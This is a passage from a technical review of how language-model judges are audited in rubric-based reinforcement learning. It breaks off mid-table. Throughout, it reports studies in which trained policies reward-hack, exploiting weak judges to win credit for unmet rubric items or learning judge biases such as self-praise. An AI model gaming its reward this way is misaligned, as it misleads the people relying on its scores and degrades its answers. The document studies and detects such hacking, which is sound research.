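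The upper limit prevents a different kind of reward hacking. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded plausibility directly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to repeat predictable phrases. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it got after training on constraints alone.

Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised the constraint score from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The constraint gain was less than half of the gain from rewarding constraints alone, but much of that larger gain came with worse answers. On newly passed prompts, quality fell by only 0.28 points with CALIF.

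A simpler remedy is to increase the standard penalty for drifting from the original policy. With a penalty strong enough to restore quality, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's constraint score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

### Crediting rubric items that the response doesn't meet

A rubric can include the task itself, but a judge then has to decide whether the response meets each item, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their panel and the training judge scored the same responses to 300 held-out prompts against the same rubrics, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

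They wanted to know how much of the policy's latest progress was real. At each checkpoint, they therefore looked only at rubric items that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in R_t} w_k}{\sum_{k \in C_t} w_k}$$

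Here $C_t$ is the set of items, across all prompts, that the judge newly credits at checkpoint $t$, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$. If the judge newly credits items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is 50%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
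| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit went to items that the panel unanimously judged unmet. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new medical credit that the panel unanimously rejected also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

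The rise in the rate is more informative than its starting level, because the rate could be high even if the policy had learned no tricks. Counting only new credits leaves out items that the policy has met all along, which are probably the easiest to judge, and keeps borderline items whose verdict changed by chance.

HealthBench is a partly independent check because physicians wrote its rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, applied them. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

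### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The rates would be lower bounds if unanimous rejections were nearly always right. To test the panel, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 items in each field. The results below are F1 scores averaged over met and unmet items, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

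| Source of the verdicts | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

On this test, the strong training judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so the panel isn't obviously right when it disagrees with that judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been deserved. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel errors, because the same panel found no such rise under the strong judge and the HealthBench score also fell.

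The expert test used different rubrics, and its responses came from older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It therefore can't show how accurate the panel is on responses a policy has learned to write for a particular judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each set-up only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Error rates with different denominators

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of all its verdicts on the untrained model's medical responses. The exploitation rate at the first checkpoint was 39%, but that is a share of new credits only, so the two figures don't show that errors almost quadrupled.

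Suppose a judge marks 1,000 items of equal weight, of which the responses truly meet 400. The judge credits 440 items, 96 of them wrongly. Eighty of the credits are new since the last checkpoint, and 36 of those are wrong. The same verdicts then give four different error rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credits as a share of all verdicts | 96 / 1,000 | 9.6% |
| False-positive rate | 96 / 600 | 16% |
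| Wrong credits as a share of all credits | 96 / 440 | 22% |
| Wrong credits as a share of new credits | 36 / 80 | 45% |

These rates measure different things, and none of them is the "real" error rate. The false-positive rate measures how often the judge credits items that the response fails to meet, while the share of new credits describes what the policy is currently learning from. An auditor can track either one over time, as Mahmoud and colleagues do in reporting the rise from 39% to 65%. Their two published measures also use the panel differently, since the 10.3% counts items that a majority of the panel rejected, while the exploitation rate requires all three members to reject them.

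### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge had been wrong in each of the 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. They then sorted the descriptions into three groups, illustrated below with the paracetamol question from the discussion of rubrics.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the item | 36.0% | The item asks for the maximum dose and the gap between doses, and the response gives only the dose |
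| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The response says to leave a gap, and the judge credits it with saying four hours |
| The judge accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The item asks for a warning about other products that contain paracetamol, and the response warns about alcohol |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy mostly learned to produce more of the same errors. The proportions may be similar partly because language models both described and classified the mistakes.

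These results complicate the advice on writing objective items. An item that covers one claim and requires the response to state it outright leaves little room for the first two kinds of mistake, which make up 71% of the total. A judge could therefore do well on such items and still be easy to exploit through the looser items in the training rubric. An auditor should also include some of the rubric's compound and loosely worded items, and have experts decide whether responses meet them.

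### What the rubric leaves out

The policy can also exploit gaps in the rubric. Suppose it adds a long list of drug interactions to its paracetamol answer, and several are false. If no rubric item covers interactions, the false claims don't lower its score.

To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues made two comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
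|---|---|---|
| Training judge and panel, both using the rubric | Responses and rubric | One of the judges misapplied the rubric |
| Panel with the rubric and panel without it | Responses and judges | The rubric misses or misweights something |

The second comparison was between responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and responses from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

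They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses became 2.8 times as long, whereas constraint training had shortened them to a few words. Both changes followed from what the reward counted. Items that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Items that require the response to be correct or to avoid something made up 8.6%. During training, the share of items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

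The weights correlate with the loss of quality, but the researchers didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test whether the weights caused it. The judges without a rubric were still told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they probably made the judges harsher on the trained policy. No human experts checked this comparison.

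Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones.

Adding more items about what to avoid, an obvious next step, would make the judge harder to audit. An auditor can often use code or a reference answer to check whether a response gives the maximum dose, but an expert has to check all of a long response to confirm that it contains no false claims.

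### Biases that take hundreds of steps to appear

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training set-up with a bias that they choose. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second looks for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

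$$r = J + \alpha b$$

where $J$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features are particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise for the response itself. Because the researchers know the size of the bonus, they can separate it from the rubric score and see when the policy starts to exploit it.

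They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following prompts. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began and an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among successful responses.

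| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both datasets, the policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature the judge favoured already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the useful behaviour that accompanies it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the delays matter for audits. Although the judge favoured self-praise from the first step, the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

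The hacked policies performed worse on the tasks. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks don't always show this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 without an added bias. The researchers suspect that the comparing model was biased toward some of the same tricks.

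### Changing the rubric at every step

If the policy exploits a rubric because the same items earn reward at every step, changing the items might make exploitation harder. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this by leaving out a random part of the rubric each time they calculated the reward. If $m_k$ is 1 for an item they keep and 0 for one they drop, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

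where $w_k$ and $s_k$ are the item's weight and the judge's verdict, as before. All responses to a prompt face the same reduced rubric within a step. Otherwise GRPO would compare responses marked on different items, and a response could win because it had drawn an easier set.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, used the same rubrics to score responses to prompts from outside the training set. When a Qwen3-8B policy was trained on medical prompts without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points during training.

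The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Share of items dropped | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: gap | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline, especially on scientific questions, but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. Smaller policies benefited less consistently. For a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the medical items made no difference to the stronger judge's score, and the gap grew slightly.

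Repeated items weaken the method because one copy may remain after another is dropped. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items together, which further improved the stronger judge's score.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science policy's best checkpoint scored 67.5%, ten points above the late-training average with half the items dropped. Taking the best of several scores slightly overstates performance, but a developer who had regularly checked the policy against a better judge could have kept that checkpoint.

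Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't explain why the two scores diverge, because it would shift a score by the same amount throughout training. The CHERRL experiments give a reason to doubt this: a judge's preference can stay the same while its effect grows, because the policy produces more of what the judge likes. Similarly, if the stronger judge disliked long answers, its scores would fall as the answers got longer. Yang and colleagues accept that their test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change with the policy, and they look for further evidence in the items that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits and in how the responses change.

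### Why an audit needs responses from the current policy

A judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the judge never changes. Suppose that a share $p$ of the failing responses contain a feature that the judge likes too much. If the judge accepts those at a rate of $f_1$ and other failing responses at a rate of $f_0$, its overall false-positive rate is

$$f = p f_1 + (1-p) f_0$$

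Suppose the judge accepts 90% of failing responses that praise themselves and 5% of other failing responses. If 1% of failing responses praise themselves, the false-positive rate is 5.9%. If training raises that share to 80%, the rate rises to 73%. An audit of the untrained model's responses would have measured the 5.9% rate correctly but given almost no indication that it could rise to 73%.

Zhou's self-judging experiment showed this kind of increase directly, using known answers. Mahmoud's and Yang's results suggest a similar increase for rubrics, although they depend on other language models. The exploitation rate stayed flat under GPT-OSS-120B, so the increase isn't inevitable, but an auditor can't tell whether it has occurred without testing later responses.

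An early audit can still identify weaknesses. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the mix of mistakes was much the same throughout training, so the first few hundred errors would have been a good guide to the kinds that came later, though not to their number. If a feature such as self-praise is rare at first, the auditor can add it to failing responses and test whether the judge becomes more lenient. This estimates $f_1$ before the policy has found the weakness, but it can't estimate $p$, which depends on what the policy learns.

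Developers can also use cheaper signals to decide when to audit again. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each prompt, and measure how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{prompt and rubric}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is an average log-probability per token, as in CALIF. $\Delta$ is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. $\Delta$ measures closeness to the rubric's criteria, so it can't show that those criteria are wrong.

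Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training records for signs of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, and estimates the step at which the shortcut took hold. In the six hacked CHERRL runs, the best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

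## What makes open-ended work hard to judge, and how much of it proxies reproduce

Testing a judge on the current policy's responses keeps an audit up to date, but the audit can still leave out whatever makes essays hard to judge.

### Construct validity

An examiner can mark a written driving test without error, and the result can still predict poorly whether someone can park, because the test omits part of what it is meant to measure. Social scientists would say that the test lacks construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the concept behind it.

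Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this idea to language-model judges. They distinguish validity from reliability, which only requires repeated measurements to give stable results. They also list seven components of construct validity, two of which matter most for a judge audit. Content validity means a test includes every relevant aspect of the concept. Predictive validity means its results predict other things related to the concept. For an audit, this would mean accuracy on proxies predicts accuracy on open-ended tasks, which only experiments can establish.

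High coverage doesn't guarantee content validity. An auditor could add a word limit to every WildChat prompt and have a known result for 100% of the tasks, without checking any of the advice in the responses.

Human raters can consider the whole response, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence of validity, since researchers often collect the ratings under vague or inconsistent definitions. Their example is SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, looking at five summaries at a time. Later studies had language models rate the same summaries on other scales, singly or in pairs, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency. A high correlation between the human and model scores doesn't show which quality the judge was rating.

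### Seven sources of difficulty

Suppose a small charity asks for a plan for spending a £20,000 grant. The table lists seven reasons the plan might be hard to judge and shows whether each kind of proxy can test a judge on each one. The answers follow from how the proxies work, not from experiments.

| Source of difficulty | Example | Constraints | Objective rubric items | Planted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
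| Many acceptable answers | One plan repairs the van, another hires a part-time fundraiser, and both are good | Partly | Partly | No |
| Criteria that conflict | One plan would help more people, but the other is less risky | No | No | Partly |
| Criteria nobody wrote down | The plan proposes replacing the volunteer who asked for it | No | No | Partly |
| Qualities of the whole text | Each section is sensible, but together they need more staff than the charity has | No | Partly | Partly |
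| Expertise the judge lacks | The plan spends money given for one purpose on another, which charity law may forbid | No | Partly | Yes |
| Disagreement among competent people | Two experienced managers disagree about keeping some of the money in reserve | No | No | No |
| Polish without substance | A confident, well-organised plan relies on an unrealistic forecast of donations | Partly | Yes | Yes |

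When many answers are acceptable, the judge has to recognise very different plans as equally good. A word limit applies to both the van plan and the fundraiser plan, so it can test whether irrelevant differences affect the judge's verdict, but not whether the judge can recognise the merits of both. Rubric items have the same limitation. With planted errors, the judge compares two versions of one plan, so the difficulty doesn't arise.

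*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Judges' scores correlated less with the average human rating among responses of similar quality. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. The result still matters for training, because if a judge always scores the van plan slightly above an equally good fundraiser plan, GRPO will steer the policy towards van plans.

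When criteria conflict, judges can disagree about which response is better even if they agree on how the responses differ. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026), 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. This figure excludes two judges with a strong position bias and all comparisons in which a judge's answer depended on the order of the responses. In one case, every judge with a consistent view found one home-workout plan more specific and the other more insightful, but the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better.

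The researchers also found that when two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, with a minimum of 20, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. An audit of single items would miss this difference. A rubric with fixed weights avoids the problem if training uses the same weights, but a judge that gives one overall score, like Olmo 3's chat judge, has to decide how to weight the attributes.

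Planted errors test some of this, because the judge has to decide how many points to deduct for a fault. But the damaged version is never better than the original in any other way. If the designer also improved its writing, the judge would have to weigh the better prose against the fault, and the designer would no longer know which version should win unless the fault was serious.

Once someone turns an unwritten criterion into a constraint or rubric item, the judge no longer has to think of it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a set of questions for people who use language-model judges, therefore includes "What do the criteria miss?" A designer can preserve the difficulty by adding the proposal to replace the volunteer and giving the judge only its usual instructions. This tests only the unwritten criteria that the designer thought of, which are probably the more obvious ones.

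Some qualities, such as emphasis and the structure of an argument, depend on the whole text. A word limit also applies to the whole text, but checking it only requires counting. Experts could agree that the charity's plan needs too many staff, and an auditor could use their verdict as a rubric item. Planted contradictions test whether the judge can connect distant passages. A badly built argument or misplaced emphasis is much harder to plant, because the designer would have to rewrite much of the text and might change its quality in other ways.

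A rubric can easily hide a judge's lack of expertise by accident. If an item gives the maximum dose as eight tablets, a judge can apply it without any medical knowledge. To test that knowledge, an expert can plant a wrong dose and leave the judge to recognise it. If a language model plants the errors, the test covers only mistakes that the model can produce.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares judges with experts and crowd workers. When the two groups' majorities disagreed about a pair of responses, three open-weight judges matched the crowd 39.5% to 46.3% of the time and the experts 32.7% to 34.0%. The judges' lower agreement with the experts may reflect a lack of expertise or a difference in taste. The judges also reversed their preferences on 24% to 45% of items when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

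Proxies are most useful for testing whether polish misleads a judge. A designer can replace a realistic forecast with an unrealistic one without changing the confident prose around it. Objective rubric items test the same weakness when the policy states a wrong fact persuasively. Constraints such as word limits test it only partly, because good writing may distract a judge from a violation, but a judge who counts the words will still find it.

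Language-model judges have well-known weaknesses on open-ended tasks. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists earlier findings of biases towards length, sentiment and authority. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges without a reference answer rate generously, because most responses seem strong in isolation. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score only 50.1% of the time. This figure doesn't give Llama's error rate, because ties count as failures and GPT-4's preferences can be wrong. But a judge that gives most responses similar scores has little room to penalise a mistake in a well-written response.

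### When more than one verdict is defensible

Disagreement among competent people is the only difficulty in the table that no proxy reproduces, because a proxy needs a known result. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two common reasons a task may have no single correct response. The instruction can be ambiguous, with too little context to tell what someone wants, or it can use a vague concept, such as "stereotype", that nobody has defined well.

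The usual way to validate a judge hides this problem. Several people each choose one rating, and the most common choice counts as the correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and compares it with response-set ratings, in which each person selects every rating they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten people decide whether each of two plans is realistic.

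| | Forced choice: yes | Forced choice: no | Would accept yes | Would accept no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second plan | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The ten raters' forced choices are identical for both plans, but the raters firmly disagree about the first plan and would all accept either answer for the second. If a judge answers "no" to both, the usual method counts two errors, although none of the raters would object to the second verdict. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal this difference unless the options include one for every combination of acceptable answers, such as "either answer is reasonable".

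This can change which judge looks best. In an early case study, they compared five judges on whether comments were toxic. The data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With an assumed rate of 0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small's on 6%. At 40%, the figures were 42% and 100%. Mistral Small probably called almost everything toxic, so this example is more useful for illustrating the problem than for estimating its usual size.

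The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response-set ratings.

With response sets, an auditor can keep some items that would be excluded if each item needed one correct answer. For example, experts might disagree about whether a plan deserves a 3 or a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 but all reject a 1, so a judge that gives it a 1 has made an error. But if each possible verdict has firm supporters, as with the first plan, the auditor can only report which group the judge agrees with.

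### What disappears when an auditor keeps only agreed items

Keeping only the items on which nearly all experts agree makes the correct verdicts trustworthy, but it also changes the mix of items. If a share $q$ of the judge's work consists of such items, its overall error rate is

$$e = q\,e_{\text{agreed}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{contested}}$$

Suppose experts agree on 60% of items, and the judge is wrong on 5% of those and 30% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 15%, but an audit that uses only the agreed items would measure 5%. The 30% rate is meaningful only for contested items that have a right answer some experts missed, because the judge can't be wrong about an item that has no right answer.

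Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show how concentrated errors can be. They built 60 judges by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 difficult questions, each with a model's answer and the verified answer, and decided whether the model was right. The researchers then sorted the items by how much the judges agreed.

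| Agreement among the 60 judges | Items | Source of the correct verdict | Accuracy, by type of prompt | Errors | Share of errors that were false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 429 | The judges' shared verdict | 100% | 0 | – |
| At least 90% ("near-agreement") | 124 | The judges' majority verdict | 93.6% to 98.1% | 263 | 29% |
| Below 90% ("ambiguous") | 47 | Manual review | 61.8% to 66.3% | 1,004 | 78% |

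Much of the large accuracy gap between the last two rows follows from how the subsets are defined. Since the majority verdict counts as correct on the near-agreement items, average accuracy there can't fall below 90%. On the ambiguous items, more than 10% of the judges must be wrong whichever verdict is right. The subsets also depend on agreement among judges, not people, and the questions are closed, with the reference answer supplied. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much worse judges become on open-ended work.

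The 47 ambiguous items make up 8% of the set but produced 79% of the errors. Without them, the measured error rate would fall from 3.5% to 0.8%, and about nine in ten of the false positives would disappear. An auditor who keeps only the unanimous verdicts of a reference panel makes a similar selection.

Evidence based on human disagreement supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In the same study, people agreed more about whether sentences were positive or negative than about how toxic they were. On a seven-point scale, the average error per sentence exceeded half a point for 3% of the judge designs on sentiment and 83% on toxicity. This comparison covers only two tasks, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues also found that judges' scores tracked human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, although here too a narrower range of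 average ratings could explain some of the drop.

The same selection can remove a whole type of question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four judges assessed responses to legal questions. The last column shows their agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| What the judges assessed | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
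|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response attempted an answer | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Whether the answer was correct | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Whether the sources supported its claims | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |

An auditor who kept only the items with the highest agreement would keep nearly all the questions about whether a response attempted an answer, but fewer of the questions about whether the sources supported it. The audit would look large and reliable but would mostly test an easy judgment.

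Experts can reduce the problem by discussing contested items instead of discarding them. Some disagreements end when one expert points out a sentence the others missed. Those items are hard but have a right answer. The auditor should also report how many items remained unsettled, so readers know how much of the judge's work the error rate leaves out.

### How many failures are plain errors

A developer could reply that most of this matters little in practice, because bad responses to open-ended prompts often contain a wrong figure, ignore an instruction or leave out something the user asked for. If these faults cause most of the harm, an audit of how well the judge detects them covers what matters, even if it can't show whether a van is better than a fundraiser.

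The results from Cao and colleagues give this reply some support. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on most attributes, including harmfulness (91.5% of the time), but they agreed less often on which response was more factually accurate (64.2%) and which had the more correct final answer (66.0%). So some of what looks like a difference in taste may be a factual mistake by one of the judges, and proxies are good at detecting such mistakes. Differences in taste could also cause the disagreement about facts, if a judge that prefers a response for its style then rates its facts more favourably.

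Little data exists on how much open-ended work is objectively checkable. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify short English prompts from WildChat by whether they allow one valid response or several. It classified 8,817 as closed-ended and 26,070, about three-quarters, as open-ended. Responses to some of the open-ended prompts can still be partly checked. Of these prompts, 23.6% asked for an explanation of a concept and 23.5% for help developing a skill (a prompt could belong to several categories), and responses to both usually contain verifiable facts. But 58.0% asked for creative content, where a response can be dull even if it has no factual errors.

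The share of rubric items and constraints that code can check depends on the task. Code can check about 61% of the items in Yu and colleagues' rubrics for image questions, but only about 22% of Peng and colleagues' training constraints. Neither set represents ordinary requests, and experts could settle some of the items that code couldn't.

Even a specific rubric item can require judgment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the items that the experts marked as not met, but on only 22% to 49% of those the experts marked as met. The probable reason, according to the paper, is that judges and experts treat partly met items differently. If so, many of these disagreements are about how much is enough to count an item as met.

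The share of checkable items also isn't the figure a developer most needs, because one unchecked item could matter more than ten checked ones. Experts could test the reply better by finding the judge's errors in a sample of open-ended work and sorting them into plain mistakes and matters of judgment. If 80% of the serious errors were plain mistakes, proxies would test the judge on most of what matters.

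That percentage would probably fall during training. A judge that reliably catches wrong figures and violated instructions trains the policy to avoid them, so more of the remaining bad responses fail in other ways. The constraint-trained policies were an extreme case, since they broke fewer rules but wrote worse answers.

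## Whether accuracy on checkable tasks predicts accuracy on open-ended ones

Proxies leave out some of what makes essays and plans hard to judge, but a judge that does well on proxies might handle those difficulties too. Transfer is the extent to which a judge's accuracy on checkable proxies predicts its accuracy on open-ended tasks. An auditor who wants to report an error rate needs the rate itself to transfer, so that a judge that is wrong on 5% of proxies is wrong on about 5% of open-ended tasks. A developer choosing between two judges needs only their ranking to transfer.

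No checker can supply the open-ended half of the comparison, so studies of transfer rely on human ratings or preferences.

### The same judges on three criteria

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test because it keeps the judges, answers and human raters the same and changes only the criterion. Five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people also rated each answer. Task quality, the checkable criterion, measures whether an answer meets the task's verifiable requirements. The researchers class the other two criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up claims), as subjective.

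| Criterion | Correlation between a judge and a rater | Correlation between two raters | First as a share of second | Correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.349 |

On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the raters agreed among themselves, but they agreed with the raters much less. Agreement among the judges was therefore a misleading sign of accuracy.

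Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the judges' average score agreed with the mean of two raters more closely than a third rater did. On task quality, averaging two judges was enough to beat the third rater. On the other criteria, all five together fell short, and the researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would not close the gap. However, the remaining gap is small. The cosines of the angles they report give correlations on linguistic acceptability of about 0.38 for the five-judge average, 0.43 for the third rater and 0.25 for a typical single judge. On hallucinations, the correlations are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.29. Much of a single judge's shortfall therefore seems to be noise that averaging removes, although a developer who trains with one judge still gets that noise.

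The study has only one checkable criterion, and the distinction between checkable and subjective is unclear, since it is often possible to check whether an answer invents a fact. The pattern also varies between languages. In Bengali, judges agreed with each other far more than with people (a difference of 0.227), but in Telugu the difference was only 0.005.

### Creative writing without obvious errors

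If judges mostly detect errors, they should do badly when neither response contains any. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of responses to creative-writing prompts in English and Chinese. Twenty models wrote the responses, and an automatic screen removed any with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses were similar in length.

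The table shows how often each type of scoring model chose the preferred response. A sequence classifier outputs a score directly, while the generative reward models write out their reasoning first.

| Type of model | Number | Average accuracy | Range, English and Chinese scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
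| General-purpose models used as judges | 14 | 53.9% | Up to 68.7% |

According to the paper, reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and instruction-following. The fall to 52.7%, close to chance, is strong evidence that a high score on that kind of benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model judges fiction well.

The evidence that reasoning first helps is weaker. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs, and that model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, no better than the best sequence classifier. General-purpose judges with extended reasoning did no better than those without it, so something else about the top-scoring model may explain its result.

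Some details weaken the comparison further. One of the four classifiers was built to score mathematics, so its failure on poetry is unsurprising. Two of the classifiers have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Length may still affect the results, because the preferred English responses varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. No judge could be expected to reach 100%, since one annotator in three could disagree with a label.

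### Seven reward models on two tests

Comparing the same models on both kinds of task better shows whether the ranking transfers. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models on user preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, covering creative and everyday requests. The table compares these results with the models' scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, safety and instruction-following.

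| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday preferences |
|---|---|---|
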